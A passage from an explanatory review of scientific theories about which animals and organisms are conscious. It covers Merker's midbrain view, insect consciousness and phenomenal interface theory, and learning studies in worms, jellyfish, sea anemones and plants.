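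The model's weak point is the claim that experience needs two tiers of prediction. Key and colleagues support it by saying that damage to these circuits disrupts human experience, but most rival theories also predict that damaging so much of the cortex would disrupt experience.

### Self-monitoring and warm blood

According to higher-order theories, an experience is conscious only if the brain also represents its own mental state. Supporters often locate this ability in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Fish and insects have no prefrontal cortex, but they could still be conscious under these theories if a simple form of the ability is enough, since even a simple brain might mark some of its perceptions as more reliable than others.

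Joseph LeDoux favours a theory of this kind, but he denies only the most advanced form of consciousness to other animals. He distinguishes three forms, following the psychologist Endel Tulving. Autonoetic consciousness is awareness of oneself as a being with a past and a future. Noetic consciousness is awareness of facts and objects, for example that something is food. Anoetic consciousness is a vague feeling without either kind of awareness. LeDoux thinks the autonoetic form may be unique to humans, partly because it seems to depend on prefrontal areas that other animals lack. He allows that other mammals may have simpler forms, although he doubts that anyone can prove it. An animal with only anoetic consciousness would still be minimally conscious, so his view is compatible with rats having experiences.

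Nicholas Humphrey, who worked with the blindsighted monkey Helen, links consciousness to warm blood. In his theory, sensation began as a bodily response to a stimulus, such as wriggling away from a touch. Later the brain stopped carrying out the response and instead sent the command back to the area that had received the stimulus. Experience arises when these signals circulate for long enough to form a complex, lasting pattern. Warm nerve cells transmit signals faster and recover sooner, so Humphrey thinks only mammals and birds could keep the signals circulating long enough.

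Body temperature is a doubtful way to separate conscious animals from others. Swordfish heat their eyes and brains when they hunt, and bumblebees warm themselves up before they fly. Signals also travel shorter distances in a small brain, which might make up for slower nerves in cold animals.

### Merker's midbrain view

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker thinks the basic mechanisms of consciousness are much older than the cortex. His paper *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) starts from the work of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who treated severe epilepsy by removing parts of the cortex. They used only local anaesthetic and talked to their patients throughout. By 1954 they had performed 750 such operations, and they reported that removing even large areas never interrupted a patient's consciousness, though patients lost particular abilities or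 kinds of information.

Penfield and Jasper also studied absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on, often without knowing that anything has happened. When they stimulated the cortex with an electric current, they sometimes caused seizures by accident, including every kind except a complete absence seizure. The abnormal brain waves of an absence seizure also begin on both sides of the brain at once. From these two findings, they inferred that absence seizures start in the upper brainstem, a central region that includes the midbrain.

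According to Merker, this region's function is to select what the animal does next. An animal has to choose a target and an action and take account of its needs, and each of these depends on the other two. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, combines vision, hearing and touch in one map of the animal's surroundings. Fish and amphibians have the same structure, called the optic tectum. Neighbouring parts of the brainstem supply information about the animal's needs and possible actions. Together, these structures model a body in a world from a single point of view, and Merker thinks having such a model is the basic form of experience. In his view, the cortex adds much more detailed content.

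Breathing, for example, usually continues without our noticing, because the brainstem can adjust it without choosing a target or an action. But someone who is choking, or has fallen into a pit full of carbon dioxide, has to find the cause and do something about it, and she has a powerful feeling of suffocation.

Experiments on animals fit this account. Stimulating the midbrain and the region just above it tends to produce whole, natural-looking behaviours, such as exploring or defending against attack, while stimulating areas further forward or back tends to produce fragments of behaviour. Rats that have recovered from losing their entire cortex stand, climb, swim, groom and play. They do as well as other rats on several learning tests, and a casual observer might not notice anything wrong. Female rats that lost the cortex soon after birth can raise pups to maturity. Cats that lost theirs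 in infancy can learn to use what they see to choose the correct arm of a maze.

But these results depend on what the surgeon removes. In the nineteenth century Friedrich Goltz removed the whole forebrain from frogs, and they sat motionless and ignored prey even when starving. The rats, by contrast, still had the deeper parts of the forebrain, which help select actions.

### Children born without most of the cortex

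In hydranencephaly, most of the cortex is missing from birth, and fluid fills the space. To learn how children with this condition behave at home, Merker joined an internet group for their parents and carers, read more than 26,000 messages and kept about 1,200 that gave useful descriptions of the children. He also spent a week, partly at Disney World, with five of the families and filmed four hours of video. The children with the condition in these families were between ten months and five years old.

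Merker reports that the children smiled and laughed when pleased, and cried or arched their backs when upset. They responded differently to familiar people and preferred particular toys, tunes or videos. Some could kick hanging trinkets to make a noise, or use a switch to turn on a favourite toy. They also had absence seizures, and parents could tell when a child was "back". Merker regards the seizures as weighty evidence that the children were conscious, since consciousness can't lapse unless it was present before. But a seizure might also interrupt unconscious responses, and it would look the same to an observer.

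Key and colleagues object that Merker relied on impressions of five children, without analysing scans of their brains or testing their senses systematically. Some cortex usually survives, and a young brain can reorganise what is left. Merker had already argued in 2007 that the surviving cortex is in the wrong place to explain the behaviour. It is often in the visual areas and rarely in the auditory ones, yet the children generally hear better than they see.

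*A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* describes a six-year-old boy who lacked the whole upper forebrain, including the cortex, but still regularly turned his head and eyes towards sounds. The review notes that if experience requires the upper forebrain, this response was unconscious. Merker's theory implies that the boy consciously heard the sounds. His behaviour fits both views, so it doesn't settle whether consciousness needs the upper forebrain.

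Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but distinguishes wakefulness from phenomenal consciousness. This is a serious objection to the view that the midbrain produces consciousness, because the midbrain could be necessary for consciousness without producing it.

### Why damage to the cortex causes blindness

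People with blindsight still have a working superior colliculus, yet they report no visual experience in the affected part of their visual field. In rodents and primates, removing the superior colliculus has only modest effects on vision. Both facts seem to count against Merker's view.

His defenders distinguish the capacity for experience from the content of particular experiences. They say that in mammals the cortex supplies most of the visual content, so damaging it removes visual experience but not consciousness. Damage to the cortex can also stop an intact midbrain from working normally. In 1966 James Sprague removed the visual areas of the cortex on one side of the brain in cats, which then ignored things on the opposite side. When he also removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, the cats began to respond again, apparently because that colliculus had been suppressing the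 other one.

The distinction between capacity and content protects the theory but makes the human evidence less useful for understanding other animals. In a fish, the midbrain would have to supply both the capacity for experience and most of the content, and blindsight provides no evidence that a midbrain can supply visual content by itself.

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt avoid this problem by proposing that the optic tectum was the original centre of conscious perception and still is in fish and amphibians, and that this role gradually moved to the forebrain in reptiles, birds and mammals. If they are right, we can infer little about fish from human blindness after damage to the cortex. Their proposal is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from fish.

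### Birds and their differently arranged forebrains

Birds and mammals both have a forebrain region called the pallium. In mammals it forms the layered cortex, but in birds most of it consists of clusters of cells. For much of the twentieth century, anatomists mistook these clusters for enlarged basal ganglia, deep brain structures that they associated with instinct. An international group of researchers renamed the clusters in the early 2000s.

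Bird and mammal brains are more alike in function than in appearance. Nieder and colleagues recorded from a part of the crow forebrain that is near the back of the brain but has connections much like those of our prefrontal cortex and a similarly rich supply of dopamine. A raven has about 1.2 billion nerve cells in its pallium, roughly as many as a capuchin monkey has in its much larger cortex. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that nerve fibres in parts of the pigeon and barn owl forebrain cross at right angles, as they do in the mammalian cortex.

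If birds are conscious, consciousness doesn't require a six-layered cortex. Anyone who denies that fish feel pain then has to name something else that birds and mammals share and fish lack, such as a large pallium with many two-way connections. But consciousness in birds wouldn't show that a midbrain is enough, because birds also have a large forebrain.

### Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria and the lamprey

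In *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, Feinberg and Mallatt (2020) list features that they think together produce consciousness in a living animal. They divide these into those that produce images of the world and those that produce good and bad feelings.

Mental images depend on maps in the brain. Neighbouring points in a scene stimulate neighbouring cells in the eye, which connect to neighbouring cells in the brain. Feinberg and Mallatt argue that conscious images require detailed sense organs, maps at several stages of processing, and a place where maps from different senses converge. Good and bad feelings require circuits that mark stimuli as good or bad and influence what the animal does. Feinberg and Mallatt also list attention, memory and a brain with many nerve cells, perhaps more than 100,000.

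They conclude that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods are conscious and that most worms are not. The suggested minimum number of nerve cells is a problem for this conclusion. A fruit fly has roughly 140,000 nerve cells in its brain, but some parasitic wasps have fewer than 10,000 in their whole nervous system. Either these wasps aren't conscious, though other insects are, or the threshold is wrong.

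Lampreys are jawless fish whose line separated from that of jawed vertebrates very early. If they are conscious, all living vertebrates may have inherited consciousness from a common ancestor. *Consciousness in Jawless Fishes* compares the adult lamprey with the criteria:

| Criterion | Evidence from adult lampreys |
|---|---|
| Mapped senses | The eyes project to an orderly map in the optic tectum |
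| Convergence | Lampreys can sense electric fields, and a map of this sense in the tectum combines with the visual one |
| Communication between brain regions | The pallium sends signals to the tectum, and the tectum sends signals back through the thalamus, a relay station |
| Attention | Dopamine cells detect striking visual stimuli and send signals back to the tectum |
| Circuits for good and bad | Dopamine cells also connect to the basal ganglia, and another structure, the habenula, probably helps to produce avoidance |
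| Learning from reward and punishment | Not shown |

The row is missing partly for practical reasons. The adult lampreys that researchers can obtain have no appetite, so food doesn't work as a reward. In one set of experiments, a weak light, sound, smell or mild shock came a few seconds before a strong light or shock, and the lampreys didn't learn to associate the two. They might do better in a test that suits them.

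Young lampreys spend several years buried in riverbeds. Their eyes can't form images until the larvae change into adults, which is also when the tectum develops its layers. The review therefore suggests that a lamprey might begin life unconscious and become conscious later, though hardly anyone has studied the larva's brain. Much of the evidence for maps in lampreys has no equivalent in hagfish, the lamprey's closest living relatives, because hagfish have degenerate eyes and a reduced visual pathway.

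Key and colleagues object that maps don't imply experience. A mammal's spinal cord also contains converging maps of several bodily senses, and most people assume that it feels nothing. Feinberg and Mallatt can answer that maps count only in combination with the other features. But they still assume that an animal with the right maps experiences them as images, and studying the anatomy can't show whether they are right.

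### The argument that insects are conscious

In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extended Merker's view to insects. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, restate the argument, which has four main steps:

1. Experience doesn't require reflection or a sense of oneself as a subject.
2. In humans, the capacity for experience depends on the midbrain and nearby structures, while the cortex shapes its content.
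3. These structures provide the capacity because they combine the senses, bodily needs and memory in one model of a moving animal in its surroundings.
4. The insect brain makes a model of the same kind, so insects have the capacity for experience.

The second step draws on Merker's evidence and on studies of anaesthesia. In a 2012 study of people waking from anaesthesia, activity returned to deep brain structures and one region of the cortex, the anterior cingulate, before the rest of the cortex. The commentator Sean Allen-Hermanson pointed out that the researchers thought minimal activity in the cortex was necessary for consciousness. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, reply that the researchers wrote "only minimal", and that the anterior cingulate receives strong signals from deeper structures. The study supports an important role for the deep structures, but it doesn't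 show that people can be conscious with no activity in the cortex.

The third step explains why a moving animal would need such a model. The animal has to separate the effects of its own movement from changes in the world, and doing this once, in a model that combines the senses, is more efficient than doing it separately for each sense. The model also lets the animal take its hunger into account when comparing a nearby flower with a distant one.

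The fourth step matches parts of the two brains by what they do:

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal in space | Superior colliculus or optic tectum | Central complex |
| Changing responses through experience | Parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Signalling bodily needs | Hypothalamus | Groups of cells that alter activity according to hunger, sleep or arousal |
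| Choosing between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, a large central region of the brain |

These similarities are probably convergent, since nobody thinks the mushroom bodies and the basal ganglia are the same organ. The argument requires only that their functions be similar. As Birch noted, though, it depends on Merker's theory as well as the comparison, so anyone who rejects the second step has little reason to accept the conclusion.

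Paul and Mendl (2016) use blindsight to show that a brain can guide action in space without visual experience. Patients with blindsight can adjust their grasp to the size of an object and avoid obstacles that they report not seeing. Klein and Barron answer that these patients have lost one kind of conscious content but kept the capacity for consciousness. That is true of the patients, who are conscious in other ways, but an insect might do everything without experience, as the patients do these few things.

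Key (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects*, argues that experience requires networks that observe the brain's own sensory processing. Klein and Barron reply that if observing means summarising sensory signals and feeding information back to earlier stages, insect brains do both. If it means something like an inner spectator, they doubt the idea helps, because we would then have to explain how the spectator has experiences.

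Another objection is that insects process harm signals largely in parallel, in the mushroom bodies and the central complex, and there is little evidence of a network that unites these signals as the human pain network does. This would count against insect pain more than against insect consciousness in general, since an insect could see or smell consciously without feeling pain.

### Phenomenal interface theory

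The 2016 argument compared particular brains without specifying exactly what they had in common. Klein and Barron (2025) try to specify it in *Phenomenal interface theory*. In *New work*, Klein (2025) describes Merker's account as one instance of the more general theory.

The theory starts from a problem that a foraging bee faces. She has to choose between nectar and pollen, avoid predators, save enough energy to get home, and take account of what her colony needs. She often gets no reward until the end of a long trip. The "phenomenal interface" is the process that turns this information into a set of options she can compare. Three kinds of information go in:

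- signals from the senses, which the brain has already partly processed
- the state of the body, such as hunger
- learned values, such as how much sugar a kind of flower usually contains

The information a bee's brain combines starts out in different forms. Her eyes, for instance, record direction relative to her head, while her flight muscles need commands relative to her body. An interface in her brain converts it all into one frame of reference centred on the animal, corrected for her own movement and for gusts of wind. In this frame, a flower has both a position and a value to her. Klein and Barron stress that the frame doesn't have to be a detailed three-dimensional picture.

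What comes out is a list of possible actions, each with a set of expected values. Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, calls these Q-values. An ordinary Q-value is one number, but the interface gives each action several, perhaps one for nectar and one for safety. This allows choices that a single score can't produce. Suppose a bee can visit three patches:

| Patch | Expected nectar | Expected safety |
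|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 8 |

*Invented figures, in arbitrary units.*

A bee that needs at least 3 each of nectar and safety should choose B, which has 4 of each, over A, which has 8 nectar and 1 safety, or C, which has 1 nectar and 8 safety. Suppose she instead picks the option with the highest weighted sum, giving nectar a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and safety a weight of 1 − *w*. A then scores 1 + 7*w*, C scores 8 − 7*w*, and B always scores 4. Whatever the weight, A or C scores at least 4.5, so she never picks B. Klein and Barron think animals face many choices of this kind. They leave open how the brain finally picks an action, a step that comes after the interface.

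In insects, the interface consists of the central complex and the mushroom bodies working together. The central complex lets an insect keep its heading, even after briefly losing sight of a landmark, and remember the distance and direction it has travelled. It also cancels the visual effect of the insect's own turns, using a copy of the command to turn. The mushroom bodies store what the insect has learned about smells and sights, and nearby cells adjust the influence of those memories. For example, a smell that a fly associates with food attracts it only when it is hungry. Signals from the mushroom bodies affect whether the central complex steers the insect towards an object or away from it, which partly answers the objection that the two structures work in parallel.

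Klein and Barron think this gives an insect a simple point of view, in which the world appears "from here" and things are good or bad for that particular insect. They exclude plants, slime moulds, cleaning robots and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, in which hunger and other drives mostly inhibit one another without entering a common frame.

The theory is a good account of what insect and vertebrate brains might share, but it adds little independent evidence that insects are conscious. Klein and Barron acknowledge that they start by assuming that activity in certain structures is enough for experience, and then describe those structures abstractly. They compare this to Thomas Hunt Morgan's work, which located genes on chromosomes before anyone knew how chromosomes carried inheritance. But breeding experiments could test Morgan's conclusions, and nobody has a comparable test for whether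 a fly has experiences.

It is also unclear how abstractly to describe the interface. The description has to cover blind people as well as sighted ones, so it can't require vision. A more abstract description would also cover insects, and an even more abstract one might cover a machine that solves the same problem. Klein and Barron say that an animal must solve the problem in the right way, but no one yet knows exactly which computation that requires.

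### What other theories imply

Current theories disagree about whether consciousness requires particular physical structures or could arise in different ones (Overgaard, *Insect Consciousness*, 2021). Global workspace theory is usually described in terms of the human cortex, but its central idea, that the brain broadcasts information widely, doesn't require a cortex. Birds might well have a workspace in the forebrain. Shanahan argued in 2016 that the case for insect consciousness is compatible with the theory's core claims. Klein and Barron, who had assumed that a workspace was too sophisticated for insects, welcomed the suggestion. Whether insects have a workspace still depends on how wide a broadcast the theory requires.

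Integrated information theory implies that consciousness is much more widespread. It uses a quantity called phi (Φ), which measures how far the causes and effects within a system depend on the system as a whole, beyond what its parts would do separately. In 2015 Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch wrote that, on this theory, consciousness comes in degrees, is common among living things and can occur in some very simple systems. Under the theory, a network in which signals only travel forwards has a phi of zero and no experience, but nervous systems almost always contain loops.

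In practice, nobody can calculate phi for a whole animal. The calculation has to compare ways of dividing the system into parts, and there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to divide even a roundworm's 300 or so nerve cells into two groups. The theory's conclusions about animals are therefore based on general features of their nervous systems, not on measurements of phi.

Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that experience depends partly on large-scale patterns of activity in the brain, such as rhythms that involve many cells at once, not just on which cell signals to which. A system that copied a brain's connections but lacked these patterns might have no experience. Many animals have such rhythms. In fruit flies, activity at 20 to 30 cycles a second grows stronger when an object matters to the fly, and Merker notes that the superior colliculus has fast rhythms much like those in the cortex. This view fits a gradual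 origin of consciousness, since rhythms can become stronger and more organised in small steps, but it doesn't specify how much organisation is enough for experience.

| Theory | Mammals | Birds | Fishes | Insects | Octopuses | Jellyfish and roundworms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key's predictive circuits | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| Higher-order theories | At least some | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unlikely |
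| Humphrey | Some | Some | No | No | No | No |
| Merker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Not discussed | No |
| Feinberg and Mallatt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phenomenal interface theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Not in roundworms |
| Global workspace theory | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unlikely |
| Integrated information theory | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably, to a small degree |
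| Godfrey-Smith | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

*Some entries draw out what a theory implies where its supporters have not given a verdict. "Unclear" usually means that the answer depends on how demanding a version of the theory one accepts.*

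## The simplest animals, and organisms without nerves

Most theories that tie consciousness to a particular kind of brain exclude jellyfish and roundworms, which makes these animals useful for testing proposed markers of consciousness. If one of them shows a marker, either the animal is conscious or the marker is weaker evidence than it seemed. The same applies to plants and single cells, which have no nerves.

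### A worm with 302 nerve cells

The nematode *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long, and biologists have mapped its whole nervous system. *What if worms were sentient* (Zalucki, Brown and Key, 2023) describes its brain as a cluster of 180 nerve cells around the throat. Signals usually pass from sensory cells through three layers of intermediate cells to the cells that control movement. More than half of the most stable connections link cells of the same kind or run back towards the sensory cells, so the nervous system has many loops.

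The worm can get used to a repeated stimulus and can learn to associate tastes, smells, temperatures and oxygen levels with other events, though about 30 years ago biologists assumed it was too simple to learn. After an electric shock, worms speed up and ignore food for a while, a response some researchers have compared to fear.

In a 2021 experiment, worms learned to find food in a T-shaped maze using touch and their sense of body position, and they still went the right way after the experimenters removed the food cues. In 2016, Barron and Klein had excluded worms from the animals they thought had experiences, because they believed worms could only search at random and couldn't head for places where they had found food before. Zalucki and colleagues argue that, by their own standard, Barron and Klein should now accept that worms have experiences. But a worm could solve the maze by learning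 to turn one way at the junction, which doesn't require a model of its surroundings.

Worms also seem to weigh danger against food. Experimenters put a harmful barrier, such as copper or fructose, between worms and diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually signals food. According to *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience* (Brown and Birch, 2025), worms are more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or they haven't eaten for a few hours.

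Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, found that illness can cancel the effect of hunger. Worms that had fasted for six hours were much more willing than well-fed worms to cross a dangerous glycerol barrier, but fasted worms with a gut infection of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* were not. The infection didn't change how worms responded to a smell alone or to glycerol alone.

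The team traced both effects to one type of nerve cell that releases serotonin. Hunger makes these cells sensitive to diacetyl, and they then release a moderate amount of serotonin, which encourages the worm to cross. Infection makes the cells even more sensitive, and they release more serotonin, which discourages crossing. When the researchers made the cells produce extra diacetyl receptors, uninfected fasting worms behaved like infected ones.

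### Whether the worm's choices are evidence of feeling

Brown and Birch point out that these choices can take as few as three nerve cells, two to sense the chemicals and one to combine their signals. The smell pushes the worm forwards, the harmful chemical pushes it back, and the worm follows the stronger signal. It doesn't seem to represent the food or the barrier as things in the world. In contrast, the bumblebees that tolerated hot feeders for better sugar had to remember which feeders were hot.

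Brown and Birch list seven ways an animal could make a trade-off, four of which involve feeling. For example, it might compare two felt urges, or follow a habit learned from past pleasure and pain. The other three are unconscious. In the one that best fits the worm, hunger simply suppresses the response to harm. They conclude that the worm's trade-offs have none of the features that would make them good evidence of sentience, while the trade-offs of crabs and bees have some.

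Zalucki and colleagues studied a similar choice, in which hunger changes how worms respond to an unpleasant smell. They identified a circuit of two sensory cells and three intermediate cells, and compared it to circuits in the human spinal cord, retina and primary visual cortex. They think none of these human regions is necessary or sufficient for experience, so they reject trade-offs as a criterion for experience in worms.

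This is a good reason not to treat the trade-off as evidence of feeling, but it doesn't show that the worm feels nothing. A circuit that can't produce experience by itself might still contribute to it as part of a larger system, as the primary visual cortex seems to do in people. *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons* notes that we can explain the worm's behaviour without mentioning experience, but that this doesn't mean the worm has none. A complete account of the nerve cells in a human brain might not mention experience either.

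The worm does surprisingly well on the eight criteria for pain, though published scores differ. Irvine counted three. Grilo (2025), in *The Conscious Nematode*, quotes Kristin Andrews as finding good evidence for four: harm receptors, integrating brain regions, a response to painkillers and associative learning. Morphine, for instance, changes how long worms take to react to heat, and the effect depends on the dose. Zalucki and colleagues add trade-offs, which makes five. Meeting five would give the worm a grade of "strong evidence", the same as true crabs received in the 2021 UK review. The reviewers did not accept the worm's trade-offs as evidence, because one reflex seems merely to inhibit another.

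*The Conscious Nematode* (Becerra, Calixto and Orio, 2023) checked the worm against a broader list of hallmarks of consciousness. It found that the worm has distinct overall states, including something like sleep, and combines information from several senses. The evidence was mixed on whether the worm evaluates things flexibly and distinguishes itself from its surroundings. There was no evidence either way on whether it attends selectively or whether its internal states are about anything in the world. Even people who accept the list could reasonably disagree about whether the worm is conscious.

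### Flatworms

Many free-living flatworms have simple eyes and a small brain with two lobes. The website Reducing Suffering lists classical conditioning among their documented abilities. In 1955 Robert Thompson and James McConnell paired a light with an electric shock, and flatworms began to respond to the light more often. Critics suspected the shocks had just made the worms more sensitive to light.

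In an experiment reported in 2013, Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin familiarised flatworms with a rough-bottomed dish, and these worms later started feeding there sooner than others did. They then cut off the worms' heads and waited for new ones to grow. After a short reminder, the familiarised worms again fed sooner than worms that had not been familiarised with the dish. Some trace of the memory must have survived outside the original brain. If so, a flatworm's learning may not depend on its brain, and such learning is weak evidence that the brain produces experience.

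### Jellyfish that learn to avoid a wall

The Caribbean box jellyfish lives among mangrove roots, which can damage its delicate skin. It has no central brain, but it steers around the roots using four small sense organs called rhopalia, each with six eyes and about 1,000 nerve cells.

In 2023 Jan Bielecki and colleagues put these jellyfish in tanks with different patterns on the walls, as Scientific American reported in *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain*. With bold black and white stripes, the jellyfish never hit the wall, so they had nothing to learn. With plain grey walls, they kept bumping into it. With grey and white stripes, which looked like distant roots, they bumped into the wall at first, but three to five bumps were enough for them to learn to avoid it by the end of the seven-and-a-half-minute session.

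The researchers also trained rhopalia removed from the animal. They showed each one moving grey bars and gave it a weak electrical pulse in place of a bump. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that the rhopalia learned after five training sessions, but not when the bars and pulses were unpaired.

Ken Cheng's commentary *Associative learning* (2023) notes that nobody had convincingly shown operant conditioning in jellyfish or their relatives before. But this learning may not have been very sophisticated, because the jellyfish already turns away from obstacles and training only changed how faint a pattern could trigger the turn. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass*, Mason and Lavery (2022) distinguish changing an existing response from learning a new, arbitrary action. A rat's spinal cord can do the first, but there is no evidence that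 it can do the second.

Because detached rhopalia also learned, anyone who takes the learning as evidence of consciousness has to consider whether a jellyfish has four separate centres of experience, each of which might continue in a dish. It is simpler to conclude that a thousand nerve cells can learn this way without feeling anything. Other scientists wanted to know how long the memory lasts, and whether it fades if the jellyfish keep seeing the stripes without hitting anything.

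### Sea anemones that learn about light

Sea anemones have a net of nerve cells and no brain. The 2021 review *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution* concluded that associative learning had mostly not been observed in animals outside the bilaterians. The one positive report it cited, on a sea anemone, had not been replicated.

Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, found clear evidence that starlet sea anemones can learn to associate two stimuli. They shone a light on the anemones while giving them a small electric shock, which makes them pull in their mouths and tentacles. They did this 20 times in 50 minutes. Ten minutes later, they shone the light alone and counted how many anemones retracted. The people counting didn't know which training each group had received.

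| Training | Anemones that retracted in response to light alone |
|---|---|
| Light and shock together | 72% |
| Light and shock at different times | 30% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |
| Before any training | 19% |

*Each group had 36 animals.*

If the shocks had only made the anemones more reactive, those that received shocks alone should also have retracted more often. In a second set of experiments, software measured the body length of about 80 anemones in each of two groups and counted only contractions of more than a tenth of that length. By this stricter measure, 49% retracted after paired training and 24% after unpaired training.

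Two years before the anemone experiment, a careful reviewer could have said that these animals probably don't learn by association, so missing evidence should not be given much weight. But the experiment tested only the simplest kind of associative learning, with one plain stimulus, no gap before the shock and no reversal of the rule.

| Animal | Nervous system | Learning reported | Parts of unlimited associative learning still to show |
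|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 nerve cells, including a small brain | Simple conditioning, a maze, some second-order learning | Learning about new compound stimuli, and the full set together |
| Flatworms | Small brain | Simple conditioning, memory of a familiar place | Most of them |
| Box jellyfish | Nerve net and four rhopalia | Avoiding a wall after bumping into it | All four |
| Starlet sea anemone | Nerve net | Linking light with a shock | All four |
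| Comb jellies | Nerve net | Very few studies | All four |
| Sponges | None | Very few studies | All four |

*Reports of second-order learning in C. elegans are preliminary.*

### Comb jellies and sponges

If comb jellies were the first group to branch off from other animals, their nerve cells may have evolved separately from ours. In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues sequenced a comb jelly's genome and found that it lacked many of the genes our nerve cells use, including those for several common chemical messengers. In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues found that some comb jelly nerve cells are fused into a continuous network, without the gaps across which our nerve cells normally signal. These differences are evidence for a separate origin, but they might instead have arisen after comb jellies split from other animals.

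If nerve cells did evolve twice, there are two kinds that evolved separately and do similar jobs. Anyone who thinks nerve cells are enough for consciousness would then have to say whether consciousness depends on what the cells do or on which kind they are. Behavioural evidence can't yet help answer this, because hardly anyone has tested whether comb jellies learn.

Sponge larvae swim, avoid light and settle sooner where there is rubble or a film of microbes. Andrews asks what we should conclude if a larva traded off darkness against rubble. She argues in *All Animals are Conscious* (2022) that the marker method all but guarantees we will judge any animal we study to be conscious, even a sponge. If a larva did make this trade-off, the mechanism would matter more than the behaviour. Two sets of cells pushing a larva in opposite directions would be even weaker evidence of feeling than the worm's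 three-cell circuit.

### Claims that plants and cells are conscious

Some researchers think consciousness extends well beyond animals. The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas argues that plants assess their surroundings and choose how to grow, and that this takes a kind of awareness. The philosopher Paco Calvo has argued that plant experience is a serious scientific question, partly because plants send electrical signals through their veins and use information from different parts of the body. In 2020 Trewavas and Calvo, with František Baluška and Stefano Mancuso, argued that consciousness helps plants behave adaptively. *Illuminating consciousness* includes plants, fungi and single cells in its survey of consciousness on Earth.

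The psychologist Arthur Reber holds that every living cell is sentient and that experience began with the first cells. He therefore doesn't have to explain how experience arose from unconscious nerve cells, but he still has to explain how it arose from unconscious molecules. He could reply that the boundary between living and non-living things is at least real and important.

In *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019), Lincoln Taiz and colleagues replied to the claims that plants are conscious. Using Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria, they put the chance that plants are conscious at effectively nil. That is too confident, because the criteria are disputed, and Trewavas or Reber would reject them from the start.

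Taiz and colleagues make a stronger case that plants don't need consciousness to do what they do. When a shoot bends towards light, for example, a growth hormone builds up on the shaded side and makes the cells there lengthen. Nothing in this process compares light with the plant's other needs or decides where the plant should grow.

A 2018 experiment found that anaesthetics stop Venus flytraps from closing and mimosa leaves from folding. Supporters of plant consciousness have compared this to losing consciousness under anaesthesia. But anaesthetics affect the membranes of many kinds of cell, and a plant that can't move hasn't necessarily lost any awareness.

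### Whether a marker that plants pass is still worth anything

Mason and Lavery collected responses that occur in organisms without nerves:

- Mimosa leaves stop closing when water drops fall on them repeatedly, but still close at the touch of a finger.
- Lidocaine weakens the mimosa's response to a lit match.
- The tendrils of one vine coil more readily around other plants than around themselves.
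- The single-celled *Paramecium* jerks backwards from an electric shock, and in one experiment it learned to do so at a vibration that came with the shock.

Sensitisation occurs in single cells too, according to *Features Relevant to Invertebrate Sentience, Part 3*, but researchers still disagree about whether they can learn by association. The best-known claim about plants is a 2016 report that pea seedlings had learned to grow towards a breeze that predicted light, but a later attempt to replicate this failed.

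Mason and Lavery conclude that a fish could show all the responses on their list and "still be no more sentient than a potato". Some of their other examples of responsiveness without sentience, such as mammals without most of the forebrain, are disputed. Plants and single cells are much less controversial examples, though Reber would object to them too.

A marker of consciousness is weaker evidence the more often unconscious things show it. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of conscious animals have a marker, and that we first thought only 10% of unconscious ones did. Finding the marker in an animal would raise a 10% chance that it is conscious to 50%. If work on plants and cells persuaded us that 60% of unconscious animals probably have the marker too, finding it would raise the same 10% chance only to about 14%. The marker would have lost most of its value as evidence, but it would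 still be of some use.

Plants don't always provide a good estimate of what unconscious animals would do, because an ability can be easy for a plant and hard for an unconscious animal, or the other way round. Similar results can also have different causes. A drug might reduce a mimosa's response by acting directly on the leaf, and an animal's response by changing activity in its brain. Only the second might involve a change in feeling. An experimenter can tell them apart by finding out where the drug acts.

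The most useful response is probably to make markers more specific. Withdrawal, sensitisation and a weaker reaction after a local anaesthetic now count for very little. Learning to prefer the place where a painkiller worked counts for more, since no plant or single cell is known to do it. Brown and Birch make one marker, trade-offs, more specific by asking whether the animal relies on memory, combines several senses and represents things at a distance.

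### Where the line might fall

The widest boundary that biologists seriously defend includes all living things. Every cell keeps itself distinct from its surroundings and responds to what helps or harms it, so drawing the line at the cell doesn't require choosing an arbitrary degree of complexity. But a human body has tens of trillions of cells, and people with damage to the spinal cord or liver don't seem to lose any capacity for experience apart from feeling in the affected parts. Reber could say that each cell has its own experience that the person never shares, but then nobody's report could be evidence against his view. If he is right, we could do very little about it, because eating, washing and taking antibiotics all kill cells.

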